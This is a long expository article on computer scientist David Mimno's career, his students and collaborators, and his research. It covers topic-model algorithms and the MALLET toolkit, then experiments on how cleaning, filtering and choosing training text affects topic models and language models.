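# David Mimno: career and research, from topic models to language-model training data

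## David Mimno's career, students and collaborators

David Mimno is a computer scientist who studies what statistical models learn from large collections of text. He is an associate professor at Cornell University and chairs its Department of Information Science, according to eCornell's *David Mimno*, a faculty profile that was current in July 2026. Most of his early papers concern topic models, which group a collection's words into themes. Many of the later ones concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. His questions have changed less than the kinds of models he studies. They include what happens when a collection contains the same document many times, when a few authors dominate it, or when someone filters it before training. He was publishing on the first two before ChatGPT existed, and his recent work ranges from the choice of training text to a 2026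 study of how repetitive AI-written stories are.

### Corpora, topic models and language models

A corpus is a collection of texts that someone uses to train or study a model. It can be the surviving literature in ancient Greek or several billion web pages. Scholars were processing corpora long before computers, and one of Mimno's favourite examples is the concordance, a book that lists every occurrence of every word in the Bible or Homer, along with its context. Making one used to take years, but Mimno told Joshua New in *5 Q's for David Mimno, Assistant Professor at Cornell University* (2018) that he now sets it as a one-day programming exercise for undergraduates.

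A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and estimates how much of each document comes from each group. In a newspaper archive, one group might contain "judge", "trial" and "verdict", and another "coach", "season" and "goal". No one specifies the topics in advance, so people read the word lists afterwards and name the ones they can.

A language model predicts text. Katherine Lee (2022), in *Memorization in Language Models*, uses the unfinished sentence "The students opened their", which could continue with "books", "laptops" or "pencils". The model gives each possible next word a probability that depends on everything before it:

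P(word | all previous words)

To write, a computer picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Training such a model takes several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, an algorithm adjusts the model on an enormous corpus so that it predicts the next word better. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of one task. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), Thalken, Stiglitz, Mimno and colleagues fine-tuned models on Supreme Court opinions that experts had labelled by the kind of reasoning the justices used. Post-training covers the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, using example answers, people's preferences between answers, and rewards. Users see the combined effects of these stages, so they can't easily tell which one produced a given behaviour.

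### From Perseus to Cornell

Before graduate school, Mimno worked for an internet auction startup, the natural language processing group at the University of Sheffield, and the Perseus Project at Tufts University, according to *David Mimno*, a biography in Journal of Digital Humanities from his postdoctoral years.

Mimno became head programmer of Perseus, a digital library of the ancient Mediterranean world. He credits its editor, Gregory Crane, with giving him his start. In the interview with New, he described two levels of support that Perseus offered. One was access, as Perseus put nearly all surviving Greek and Latin online, and most of the traffic came from outside American university addresses. The other was help with reading, as a visitor with weak Greek could click through to the kind of information found in a grammar, a dictionary and an atlas. Mimno left because he wanted to build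 a third level, in which machine learning would give people new ways to explore a collection.

His papers from those years deal with library catalogues, a more traditional problem. The earliest entry on his dblp page, *David M. Mimno*, is a 2004 paper with M. S. Patton on services for linking to authority records, the standard entries that libraries keep for names. He wrote two papers with Crane and Alison Jones in 2005. One described how to generate catalogue records from digital texts that already had a clear structure, and the other how to build a hierarchical catalogue using FRBR, a library standard that places a work such as the *Iliad* above its translations and editions, and those above particular copies. In 2006 he wrote a paper with Crane and others on what the next generation of digital libraries should look like.

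By then he was also publishing with Andrew McCallum, having joined McCallum's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst as a doctoral student. In his second year, he described his goal on his VideoLectures page, *David Mimno*, as finding new ways to help people "work with large, unfamiliar text collections". His 2007 papers addressed practical problems of this kind. One was about matching submitted papers with reviewers who had the right expertise, and another was about learning subject headings for a library of digital books.

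Mimno's doctoral thesis, *Topic Regression* (2012), predicted the text of documents from catalogue information such as author, date and place of publication. Researchers had often done the reverse, using the text to guess those facts. Mimno's approach let someone test hypotheses about the conditions in which people wrote a collection, such as whether a journal's contents changed over time. He had begun this work in 2008 with McCallum. Their paper *Topic Models Conditioned on Arbitrary Features with Dirichlet-multinomial Regression* let the expected mix of topics in a document depend on features such as its author, venue and date.

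Sources differ on when Mimno finished his PhD. His thesis is dated February 2012, and UMass NLP's *Alumni* also gives 2012, but McCallum's list of former students, UMass Computer Science's *People*, gives 2011. A defence in late 2011 and a degree early the next year would explain both dates.

Mimno then went to Princeton on a Computing Innovation Fellowship, a postdoctoral programme of the Computing Research Association, and worked with David Blei, one of the inventors of the standard topic model. They published a way to check a topic model's assumptions against the data (2011) and, with Matthew Hoffman, a faster way to fit one (2012). They also worked with a larger group on finding overlapping communities in networks. By this time Mimno was the chief maintainer of MALLET, the free toolkit through which many people outside computer science first tried topic modeling.

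Mimno most likely moved to Cornell in 2013. His papers with Blei run to 2012, and his first paper with a Cornell doctoral student appeared in 2014. He was still an assistant professor when New interviewed him in 2018, so he became an associate professor after that.

Fairly early in his time at Cornell, Mimno won a Sloan Research Fellowship, worth $55,000 over two years according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Two Cornell Assistant Professors Named Sloan Research Fellows*, and a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's grant for junior faculty. The National Endowment for the Humanities has also funded his work. The University of Illinois made him a research fellow of its information school for 2017 to 2019. He described his plans at the time in iSchool at Illinois' *Mimno selected as 2017-2019 iSchool research fellow*. He wanted to develop machine learning that gives useful results while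 respecting privacy and copyright, create a predictive theory of "data cleaning" that would explain how the flaws of a messy collection affect what an algorithm finds in it, and link text with images.

Much of this work was completed. The papers that NSF lists under award 1652536 include a method for protecting privacy by adding noise to word counts and a study of how duplicate documents distort a model, which is data cleaning in the strict sense. Two others connect words with pictures. Some papers fell outside the aims, such as a study of how readers on the book site LibraryThing use tags to redefine literary genres. Data cleaning, the second aim, matters most for his later work, because choosing and filtering a corpus for a language model is data cleaning on a far larger scale.

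### Doctoral students

Five researchers name Mimno as their doctoral adviser. The first of them, Moontae Lee, did a computer science doctorate at Cornell from 2012 to 2018, with Mimno and David Bindel as joint advisers. Most of their joint papers use matrix algebra to fit topic models from a table of how often words occur together. In August 2025, Lee (2025) listed posts as head of the Superintelligence Lab at LG AI Research and assistant professor at the University of Illinois Chicago.

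Lee also had a degree in psychology, which led to a project with Seok Hyun Jin and Mimno. He wanted to test whether people keep an opinion to themselves when they can see that it is unpopular. The three extended the "Chinese restaurant process", a mathematical model in which each new customer tends to sit at an already crowded table, to votes on answers in Stack Exchange forums. They described each forum's culture with two quantities. "Trendiness" is high where users tend to agree on a single answer, and "conformity" is high where almost all votes are positive. The management and web development forums were among the trendiest. In forums on chess or mathematics education, approval was spread over more answers and voting was still positive, while forums on religion and language were less trendy and more negative. The paper is unusual among Mimno's work, but it shares the interest in how the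 circumstances in which texts are produced shape them.

Alexandra Schofield, who finished a doctorate in 2019, studied the routine steps people take before fitting a topic model: removing very common words, reducing words to their stems and deleting repeated documents. People usually do these out of habit, so Schofield and Mimno tested whether each step helps. Schofield's doctoral work also dealt with privacy in text mining. Schofield is now an associate professor at Harvey Mudd College, with a research group that designs topic-modeling tools for scholars new to text mining.

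Laure Thompson began working with Mimno by chance. As Thompson recounts in the Center for Digital Humanities' *Meet Our New RSE, Laure Thompson!* (2024), the first years of the doctorate went to programming languages, security and systems. Thompson then took a language-processing course to meet a degree requirement and wanted to do a project on the ancient Mediterranean, and a medievalist friend suggested asking Mimno. The resulting thesis has a chapter on using computer vision to study and question the category of magical gems, ancient objects that mostly lack a known archaeological context. Thompson also notes that a paper with Mimno on steering topic models away from patterns that merely reflect authorship won a best-paper award at COLING 2018. After a period as an assistant professor at UMass Amherst, Thompson moved to Princeton in 2024 as a research software engineer.

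Maria Antoniak did a doctorate in information science from 2016 to 2022. Some of Antoniak's papers with Mimno are about online communities, including people who share stories of giving birth. Others are about measurement tools, such as the lists of seed words researchers use to look for social bias in a corpus. Antoniak's *Curriculum Vitæ* lists posts at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Copenhagen, then an assistant professorship at the University of Colorado Boulder from 2025. Antoniak was also a lead organizer of AI for Humanists, a series of tutorials and workshops on using language models in research.

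Among Mimno's students, Gregory Yauney does the work most closely related to training current language models. Yauney lists the effects of data curation and the rigorous evaluation of language models as research interests, and was a main contributor to the large pretraining study that Mimno co-wrote with researchers including Shayne Longpre and Daphne Ippolito. Yauney has continued to work on evaluation since then. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) study how reliable a test is when it uses only a small part of a benchmark.

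### Co-authors and lasting collaborators

Joint papers don't reliably show who supervised whom. Jack Hessel wrote several with Mimno between 2015 and 2020, but names Lillian Lee, a Cornell specialist in language processing, as adviser for a thesis on learning from text and images on the web. The three researchers' joint work included a way to measure which words are easy to link to a picture.

Katherine Lee was a collaborator of Mimno's, but it is unclear whether he was also her adviser. Silicon Flatirons' *Katherine Lee* describes her as a doctoral candidate at Cornell, and her 2022 slides list planned projects with Mimno on which training texts a model is likely to memorize and on how the people who assemble datasets think about privacy. She had come to the subject independently, having worked at Google since 2017 and led a 2021 paper there on removing duplicates from training data. She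 is now a researcher at OpenAI.

It is also safest to describe five more recent colleagues as co-authors. Rosamond Thalken worked with Mimno on legal reasoning. Rebecca Hicke has written with him about authorship in early modern plays and about how models use sensory language, and Andrea Wen-Yi has written with him about how multilingual models represent different languages. Sil Hamilton's papers with Mimno include a test of whether models can keep track of a whole novel. Shengqi Zhu studies how people phrase their requests to chatbots and how this changes with experience.

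McCallum and Hanna Wallach were Mimno's most important senior collaborators during the topic-model years. Wallach was a postdoctoral researcher at UMass from 2007 to 2010 and later moved to Microsoft Research. She worked with Mimno and others on how to evaluate a topic model and on how its starting assumptions affect the result. Mimno gives her particular credit for making MALLET fast and useful. Bindel, a senior collaborator at Cornell, developed the algebraic methods with Mimno and Moontae Lee.

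Mimno's humanities partnerships are more recent. He has worked with Matthew Wilkens on court opinions and fiction. One project, with Hamilton and Hicke, used a language model to extract 70,509 social networks from narratives, covering about 2.5 million individuals. Melanie Walsh co-authored the LibraryThing study. She and Wilkens also worked with Mimno, Antoniak, Thalken and Yauney to compare the borrowers of Shakespeare and Company, a lending library in interwar Paris, with present-day readers on Goodreads. Modernism/modernity's *Gregory Yauney* page summarizes that project.

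## Topic-model algorithms and the MALLET toolkit

Most of Mimno's work on topic models starts from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. Much of this work is about speed, because early LDA software was slow on large collections. Most of the rest is about improving the topics and measuring their quality.

### How LDA works

LDA uses a simplified model of how someone writes a document, which ignores word order. Each topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, so a courts topic gives a high probability to "judge" and a sports topic gives one to "coach". The writer first chooses a mix of topics, perhaps 70% courts and 30% sports for an article about a doping trial. For each word, the writer then picks a topic at random according to the mix, and a word at random from that topic's distribution.

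Nobody writes like this, but a computer can work backwards from the story. It has the words and needs to find topics and mixes that would plausibly have produced them. Gibbs sampling does this by guessing a topic for every word in the corpus and then revising the guesses one at a time. To revise the topic of a word w in document d, the program takes that word out of its running counts and gives each topic t a weight:

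weight of t = (n_td + α_t) × (n_wt + β) / (n_t + βV)

Here n_td is the number of other words in document d currently assigned to topic t. Across the corpus, n_wt is the number of times word w is assigned to topic t, and n_t is the total number of words assigned to that topic. V is the number of different words in the vocabulary. The priors α_t and β are small positive numbers that represent the model's starting assumptions, before any data, and give every topic some chance of being picked.

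The program picks a new topic at random in proportion to these weights, updates the counts and moves to the next word. The first bracket is larger for topics that are already common in the document, and the rest of the formula is larger for topics in which the word is already common. After many passes, often a thousand or more, words that appear in the same documents tend to end up in the same topics. Because the choices are random, two runs on the same corpus give somewhat different results.

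### A faster sampler

The slow part is computing a weight for every topic, for every word, on every pass. A corpus of 10 million words and a model with 1,000 topics need 10 billion weights per pass, and nearly all of them are tiny. Yao, Mimno and McCallum (2009), in *Efficient Methods for Topic Model Inference on Streaming Document Collections*, found a way to avoid most of this work. They multiplied out the formula and divided the total weight of all topics into three sums:

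- smoothing part: Σ α_t β / (n_t + βV)
- document part: Σ n_td β / (n_t + βV)
- word part: Σ (n_td + α_t) n_wt / (n_t + βV)

The document part is zero for any topic absent from the document. The word part is zero for any topic that hasn't yet been assigned the word, which is usually almost all of them.

Suppose there are three topics, with α = 0.1 for each, β = 0.01 and a vocabulary of V = 1,000 words. The topics contain 90, 190 and 40 words in total, including 20, 10 and 0 occurrences of the current word. The current document has 4, 0 and 1 words assigned to the three topics.

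| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n_t + βV | 100 | 200 | 50 | |
| Smoothing part | 0.00001 | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.000035 |
| Document part | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| Word part | 0.82 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.825 |
| Total weight | 0.82041 | 0.005005 | 0.00022 | 0.825635 |

The word part has over 99.9% of the weight. To choose a topic, the program draws a random number between 0 and 0.825635. If the number is above 0.000635, the sum of the first two parts, the program only has to consider topics 1 and 2. Skipping one topic out of three saves little, but in a 1,000-topic model a rare word may belong to only two or three topics, and the program can then skip the rest.

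The program doesn't recompute the sums from scratch. It keeps the smoothing part from one document to the next and adjusts the document part by a couple of terms each time a word changes topic. It calculates and stores most of the word part in advance, leaving one multiplication for each topic that holds the word. Yao and colleagues also packed each topic's number and count into a single integer, with the count in front. Sorting these integers puts the topics with the highest counts first, so the search usually ends quickly.

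In their experiments, more than 90% of draws fell in the word part. The sampler was about 20 times faster than a highly optimized version of the traditional one and gave twice the speedup of an earlier fast method, while using substantially less memory. It gives each topic exactly the same probability as the traditional sampler does, so the speedup doesn't reduce accuracy.

The same paper dealt with documents that arrive after training, such as today's news. Refitting the model on the old and new documents together is the most accurate approach, but it is slow. The three researchers compared faster methods against it on 1,740 machine-learning papers and 51,616 medical abstracts. Gibbs sampling on the new documents, starting from the trained topics, came closest to the results of refitting. A classifier that predicted a document's topic mix directly from its words needed only one matrix multiplication,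 but often put too much weight on the largest topic.

### Priors and metadata

Most software at the time gave every topic the same α, on the assumption that the priors hardly mattered. In 2009 Wallach, Mimno and McCallum tested this in *Rethinking LDA* by comparing equal and unequal priors, both for the topics in a document and for the words in a topic. They used patent abstracts about carbon nanotechnology, New York Times articles and newsgroup posts. Letting some topics be more common than others across the corpus helped. Unequal priors on words gave no real benefit, because they push all topics towards the same frequent words when topics should be distinct.

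Unequal topic priors improved prediction only modestly, giving each word in unseen patents a probability about 5% higher on average in a 50-topic model. They had a larger effect on the topics. The researchers had left common words such as "the" and "of" in the patents. Ordinary LDA spread these words over many topics, while the new model collected them in a few large ones. The new model was also less sensitive to the number of topics. When the researchers increased the number from 25 to 100, 80% of the words from the largest original topic stayed within seven topics. They concluded that using too many topics is less risky than using too few.

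The collections were small, with at most 1,768 documents, because the full method was slow. A shortcut that estimates the priors during sampling gave similar results and cut one run from over four hours to under 30 minutes, which made unequal priors practical for ordinary users.

Mimno had already worked on α from another direction. In their 2008 model, Mimno and McCallum let it differ between documents according to metadata:

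α_td = exp(x_d · λ_t)

The list x_d describes the document, for example with a 1 for each of its authors and for its journal. The list λ_t, which the program learns from the corpus, contains the amount by which each feature raises or lowers the expected share of topic t. The model uses these lists to predict a document's topics before processing any of its text. For a 2003 paper by Blei, Ng and Jordan in a machine-learning journal, the topic with the highest predicted share contained the words "models", "gaussian" and "mixture". For a 2004 paper in the same journal by Jordan and two different co-authors, the predicted topic contained "kernel" and "density".

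Researchers had built separate models for authors, citations and dates, each with its own mathematics and code. Mimno and McCallum compared their general model with one of each kind on artificial-intelligence papers. The general model predicted unseen text better than the date model. It did much better than the author model when given half of a document, but slightly worse when given only the author's name. The citation model did better than the general model in both tests, though only slightly when neither was given any of the text. The general model was slightly less accurate in some tests, but with it, researchers who had a new kind of metadata no longer had to design a new model.

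### MALLET

These methods reached other researchers mainly through MALLET, the Machine Learning for Language Toolkit. According to the MALLET website, McCallum wrote it, with contributions from students and staff at UMass Amherst and from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Its standard citation dates from 2002. Mimno contributed the topic-modeling package, designed the website and has maintained the toolkit for more than ten years. MALLET also classifies documents and labels words in sequence, for example to pick out the names in a sentence. Its open-source licence allows commercial use.

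A user can make a topic model in MALLET with two typed commands, one to import a folder of text files and one to fit the model with a chosen number of topics. MALLET's *Topic Modeling* guide suggests 200 to 400 topics for fairly fine detail. The program can save each topic's top words and each document's topic mix in files that other software can read. One option turns on the unequal priors from *Rethinking LDA*, and the guide recommends updating them every ten passes.

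This suited historians and literary scholars, who often had thousands of unlabeled texts and little programming experience. Shawn Graham, Scott Weingart and Ian Milligan wrote a tutorial for these scholars. Topic models also seemed more useful than keyword searches, since they can separate uses of "strain" in immunology, engineering and cookery. *Words Alone*, an essay in Journal of Digital Humanities, described MALLET as the most widely used topic-modeling tool. It said the method was appealing because it seems to produce, effortlessly and objectively, groups of words that mean more than single words. But it warned that topics can be less coherent than scholars assume, and that people who look only at the finished lists won't discover this.

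MALLET is now mature, and its developers concentrate on stability and small fixes. Many people use it from other programming languages. Antoniak wrote a wrapper for Python, and Magnusson and Mimno wrote one for the statistics language R, *An R Wrapper for the Java Mallet Topic Modeling Toolkit* (2022). The R package's code has not changed since July 2022, but it still passed automated checks on Linux, macOS and Windows in November 2026 and had 2,883 downloads in a month around then. Mimno's GitHub page also lists jsLDA, an implementation of LDA in JavaScript.

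### Checking the model and its topics

If a historian replaces words with topics and then studies how the topics change over time, the topics have to capture the changes that matter. LDA assumes that once you know a word's topic, nothing else about the document affects which word appears. In *Measuring Confidence in Temporal Topic Models with Posterior Predictive Checks*, Mimno and Blei tested this assumption on 543,112 speeches from the House of Commons between 1830 and 1891.

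For each topic, they measured how strongly the choice of words depended on the date. They then created artificial versions of the corpus in which the assumption was true, by drawing words at random from each topic while keeping the topic's size in each period fixed. Words depended on dates more in the real speeches than in the artificial versions. With 300 topics, the measure of dependence in the artificial versions was on average 81% of that in the real speeches, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance.

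The check also shows where a topic fails. One topic was about ships, and its worst-fitting words included "iron", "turret", "clads" and "wooden". The navy was replacing wooden ships with ironclads, and the topic had merged the two periods. A chart of this topic would show when Parliament discussed the navy, but not the change in its ships. Mimno and Blei presented this kind of check in *Bayesian Checking for Topic Models* (2011) as a way to find out how well a model fits and where to improve it.

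A model can also fit well and still produce topics that readers find useless. In *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011) asked two experts at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to judge 148 topics from a 500-topic model of medical grants and papers. The experts rated 90 good, 21 intermediate and 37 bad. A common fault was the "chained" topic, which joins two subjects through a shared word. For example, "fatty" and "nucleic" both go with "acids" but have little to do with each other.

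The researchers reasoned that words from different subjects would rarely appear in the same document. Their coherence score goes through all pairs of a topic's top words and adds up

log[(D(v_m, v_l) + 1) / D(v_l)]

where v_l is the higher-ranked word of the pair, D(v_l) is the number of documents that contain it, and D(v_m, v_l) is the number that contain both. The 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Scores are normally negative, and closer to zero is better.

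One bad topic began with "aging", "lifespan" and "globin", a blood protein. "Aging" appeared in 487 documents and "lifespan" in 122, and 53 documents contained both. "Globin" never appeared with either. The three pairs contribute log(54/487) = −2.2, log(1/487) = −6.2 and log(1/122) = −4.8, a total of −13.2. If "longevity" replaced "globin", the total would be −6.1, because "longevity" appears with "aging" in 42 documents and with "lifespan" in 28.

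If you pick one good topic and one flawed topic at random, the score ranks the good one higher 87% of the time. Ranking by topic size is right 79% of the time, and ranking by pointwise mutual information, an established measure of word association, is right 64% of the time. The experts had rated 18 of the 20 best-scoring topics good. The only one they rated bad combined "cortex" and "fmri", which often appear together but are different kinds of thing. Computing the score requires only the corpus, so it works for specialized collections that an outside reference such as Wikipedia would cover poorly.

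Another common test is to add a random word to a topic's list and see whether people can spot it. When ten more NIH experts tried this, the test missed many chained topics. Eight of the ten correctly picked out "virus" as the intruder in a list that mixed cannabinoids with an unrelated receptor, even though the topic was bad.

A score that predicts human judgment is not always a good target to optimize. The same researchers built a version of LDA in which assigning a word to a topic also makes related words more likely there. Average coherence rose, but in a blind comparison the experts still rated 13.5% of its topics bad, against 16.5% for ordinary LDA, a difference that could easily be chance. Later research on newer topic models similarly found that automatic scores clearly separated models that people rated about the same. In 2024 Mimno and others proposed "contextualized" coherence scores,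 which use a language model to judge topics, partly by giving it the tasks that human judges had done. This may be closer to what people do, but these scores are also automatic and need to be checked against human judgments too.

Some critics doubt that better scores would be enough. Shadrova (2021) argues that topic modeling doesn't qualify as an independent research method in the humanities because its assumptions about language are unrealistic, its results vary between runs, and researchers can't effectively test a model against a reasonable number of alternatives. Mimno's checks support part of this criticism, since the parliamentary speeches did violate LDA's assumptions. But they also show that a researcher can measure how far each topic departs from those assumptions and re-examine the words where the departure is serious.

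### Larger collections and provable guarantees

Ordinary Gibbs sampling requires many passes through the whole corpus, which is impractical for a very large library. In *Sparse stochastic inference for latent Dirichlet allocation*, Mimno, Hoffman and Blei (2012) instead processed a small batch of documents at a time. Their program runs a few Gibbs passes on the batch, scales up the resulting counts as if the whole corpus looked like it, and moves the topics part of the way towards those counts. The steps get smaller during training, so no single batch has much influence.

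An earlier method by Hoffman, Blei and Francis Bach also used batches, but its running time grew in proportion to the number of topics. The new method uses sampling, which gives most words a count of zero in most topics, and the program can skip the zeros. On 350,000 articles from Science, Nature and PNAS, it produced fewer very poor topics than the earlier method and predicted unseen articles better. Mimno, Hoffman and Blei then fitted up to 2,000 topics to 1.2 million out-of-copyright books containing 33 billion words. Increasing the number of topics from 1,000 to 2,000 hardly changed the time per document.

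The best number of passes over each document depended on the measure of quality. Ten passes gave the best average prediction of unseen text, but coherence was worse and many topics were visibly poor. Two passes gave better topics but worse predictions. Mimno and colleagues settled on three to five, which is a sensible compromise, though someone who wants topics to read might reasonably choose fewer, and someone who wants predictions might choose more.

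None of these methods is guaranteed to find the right topics in a reasonable time. *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (2012), which Mimno co-wrote, presents a method that is, assuming every topic has at least one "anchor word" that appears in no other topic. "Shortstop" might be an anchor word for baseball and "soprano" one for music.

The algorithm first chooses an anchor for each topic, using counts of which words appear together. It then describes every other word as a blend of anchors. "Pitch" belongs to both subjects, so the words that appear near it should look like a mixture of those near "shortstop" and those near "soprano". The proportions show how often "pitch" belongs to each topic, and the program uses such proportions to work out the topics. Earlier algorithms with guarantees solved many optimization problems to find the anchors, then inverted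 a matrix, an unstable step that often produced negative probabilities. The new algorithm replaced both steps with simpler ones and kept the guarantee. Mimno released a version that works with MALLET.

The guarantee holds for text that fits the model and has anchor words. Real documents don't come from a random draw of topics, as the parliamentary speeches showed, and a researcher can't learn from a proof how far a particular archive departs from the assumptions, or how the routine clean-up steps that Schofield studied change the topics. To measure the effect of a clean-up step, a researcher has to change the text, fit the model again and compare the results.

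## Experiments that change the text a model is trained on

Since 2016 Mimno and his co-authors have studied training text by changing one thing about a corpus and retraining the model. They also need to know how much two models trained on the same text differ by chance. This is easy to check with topic models, which take so little compute that they can be fitted thousands of times. Language models take far more compute to train, so the later experiments have fewer repetitions.

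### Cleaning a corpus for topic models

One routine step is stemming, which turns both "creative" and "creator" into "create". Researchers hope it will make topics clearer and more stable. *Comparing Apples to Apple* (Schofield and Mimno, 2016) tested nine ways of merging words in scientific papers, New York Times articles, IMDb biographies and Yelp reviews.

Merging words shrinks the vocabulary, which makes every word easier to predict even if the topics are no better. Schofield and Mimno therefore measured how much each model improved on a simple one with the same vocabulary and no topics. After fitting several thousand models, they found no meaningful gain in fit or coherence, and the stronger stemmers made topics vary more between runs. LDA usually put "restaurant" and "restaurants" in the same topic anyway. Merging can also destroy information, as when "apple" the company joins "apples"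 the fruit. Schofield and Mimno suggested stemming only each topic's word list after fitting the model, which makes the list shorter to read without changing the model.

In *Pulling Out the Stops*, Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno (2017) compared topic models with 524 stopwords (very common words) removed before training, removed after training or left in. They used each topic's top words to predict which topic dominated a New York Times article. With 50 topics, accuracy was 47% with the stopwords left in, 69% with them removed before training and 70% with them removed afterwards. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing stopwords from the lists of top words. The researchers still advised removing the most frequent words before training, but saw little value in building a long custom list, which takes work and can bias a model towards what the analyst already considers important.

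Other changes to a corpus mattered more. *Quantifying the Effects of Text Duplication on Semantic Models* (Schofield, Thompson and Mimno, 2017) tested the effect of adding artificial duplicates. A few did little harm, but heavy repetition of part of a collection could overwhelm its real themes. *Authorless Topic Models* (Thompson and Mimno, 2018) studied topics that merely track who wrote a text, such as a topic made up of one novelist's characters. In models of two real collections, 30% to 50% of topics were closely tied to author or similar metadata. Thompson and Mimno could predict which words were responsible, and keeping only a sample of those words' occurrences greatly weakened the tie and made the topics more stable without lowering their quality.

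Word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that similar words lie close together, were also sensitive to small changes in the training text. In 2018 Maria Antoniak and Mimno retrained several kinds of embedding on slightly different samples of the same documents and found that a word's nearest neighbours often changed, especially in small collections. They advised researchers to average over many samples and never to rely on the distances in a single model.

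### A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data

By 2023, language-model developers were making similar choices about billions of web pages and rarely publishing their reasons. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023; conference version 2024), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues tested some of these choices by pretraining 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It was the largest publicly documented experiment of its kind at the time.

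Shayne Longpre of MIT led the project while a student researcher at Google. Mimno was one of six core contributors and a primary adviser, and he worked particularly on the conclusions and recommendations. Yauney led the analysis of the filters. The NSF award that funded Mimno's research on data cleaning also supported this project.

The team started from two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. C4 is a 2019 collection of English web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The Pile combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, computer code, medical papers and court opinions. For most tests, the team fine-tuned every model on the same examples, so any systematic difference in the results had to come from pretraining.

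To study the effect of the training text's age, they built versions of C4 from pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They tested the models on five tasks with dated examples, such as identifying which publication an article came from. Scores fell by 0.41 points on average for each year between the pretraining text and the test examples, and by 2.84 points for each year between the fine-tuning examples and the test examples. The loss from mismatched pretraining text remained even when the fine-tuning examples came from the same year as the test.

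Across the five tasks, scores fell when the pretraining text was either older or newer than the test, and fell more steeply when it was older. A comparison between an old and a new model therefore depends partly on the date of the test. In one task, models were fine-tuned on news articles from 2016 and then tested on identifying the source of other 2016 articles. The model pretrained on 2016 text was correct 89.6% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the 2013 model, 84.8% for the 2019 model and 86.1% for the 2022 model, though single results like these are noisy. In models with only 20 million parameters, the age of the pretraining text lowered scores by an average of 0.08 points, so an experiment using only models of that size could easily have missed the effect.

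### Filtering for quality and toxicity

The quality filter was a classifier that Google had used for its PaLM model. It gives higher scores to pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. The toxicity filter was Perspective, a classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, trained on people's ratings of insults, threats and obscenity in online comments. The team tried several cut-offs for each filter, as well as "inverse" filters, which remove the pages with the best scores.

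| Text removed from C4 | Share kept | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality, mildest filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, strictest filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic, mildest filter | 98% | +0.2% |
| Most toxic, strictest filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

All 28 models trained for the same number of steps, so filtering reduced the variety of the text but not the length of training. Less variety might explain part of the drop in scores from toxicity filtering, but it can't easily explain all of it, because the strictest quality filter removed even more text and scores still rose slightly.

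The quality score predicted poorly which subjects would benefit from filtering. The mildest filter improved results most on academic and biomedical questions, by just over 6% each, although the classifier gives such writing low scores. Results on questions about books fell by 2.2%, even though books score highly. Only one test covers books, so this is weak evidence about books in general.

Toxicity filtering made models less likely to produce abusive text, but also worse at recognizing it. This is probably because a model writes abuse by predicting which words tend to follow one another in abusive text, and it needs much the same knowledge to identify an insult, particularly one without swear words. In this experiment, fine-tuning on labelled examples did not make up for the loss. Models recognized abuse best when trained with the inverse filter, which removed the least toxic pages.

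Quality filtering had the opposite effect and strengthened both abilities. One explanation is that highly toxic documents in the two corpora had higher quality scores on average than other documents. Books, for example, combine careful prose with strong language and sex. But this doesn't explain why removing the highest-quality pages also increased toxic output, and Longpre and colleagues concluded that a single quality score was too crude.

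They recommended that developers preserve a model's ability to recognize toxicity during pretraining and reduce its toxic output afterward. This makes sense for a company that controls the whole process, but less so for a developer who releases a model straight after pretraining, since others may use it without further safeguards.

### Choosing sources

For the last set of experiments, the team divided the Pile into nine groups of sources and trained nine models, each without one group. Removing Common Crawl, over a quarter of the text, lowered question-answering scores by 4.8% on average. Removing books lowered them by 2.7%, and removing OpenWeb, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, lowered them by 1.4%. Removing code and mathematics, almost a fifth of the text, lowered them by only 0.1%. None of the tests required programming, so this result doesn't show that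 code is useless.

Specialized text helped with its own subject in some cases. Removing PubMed, a collection of medical papers, lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%. But removing academic papers raised scores on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the web and books already cover much academic material. The academic questions also came largely from school science and reading tests, which someone could answer without reading research papers.

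The same sources contributed most to toxicity. Removing books reduced toxic output by 6.2% and recognition by 1.3%. The team nevertheless advised developers to collect more books and varied web pages, and to include as many sources as possible.

### Does similar text make a task easier?

Many researchers assume that a model does best on tasks that resemble its pretraining text. The PubMed result fits this assumption, but the result for academic papers doesn't. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested the assumption directly in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, using models of up to about 7 billion parameters that other groups had trained on C4 or the Pile.

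They measured similarity in several ways. They compared how often pairs of neighbouring words occur in the task and in the corpus. They also turned each test question into an embedding and searched the entire corpus for the closest documents. Another measure was perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly.

Similarity did matter when the task stayed the same. Yauney, Reif and Mimno asked a model whether a post came from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science, then gradually translated the posts into other languages. As less English remained, the posts became less similar to the mostly English Pile, and accuracy tended to fall. But when they asked whether posts from the same forums were written before or after noon, the model did no better than chance, even though the text was about as similar to the Pile as in the first task.

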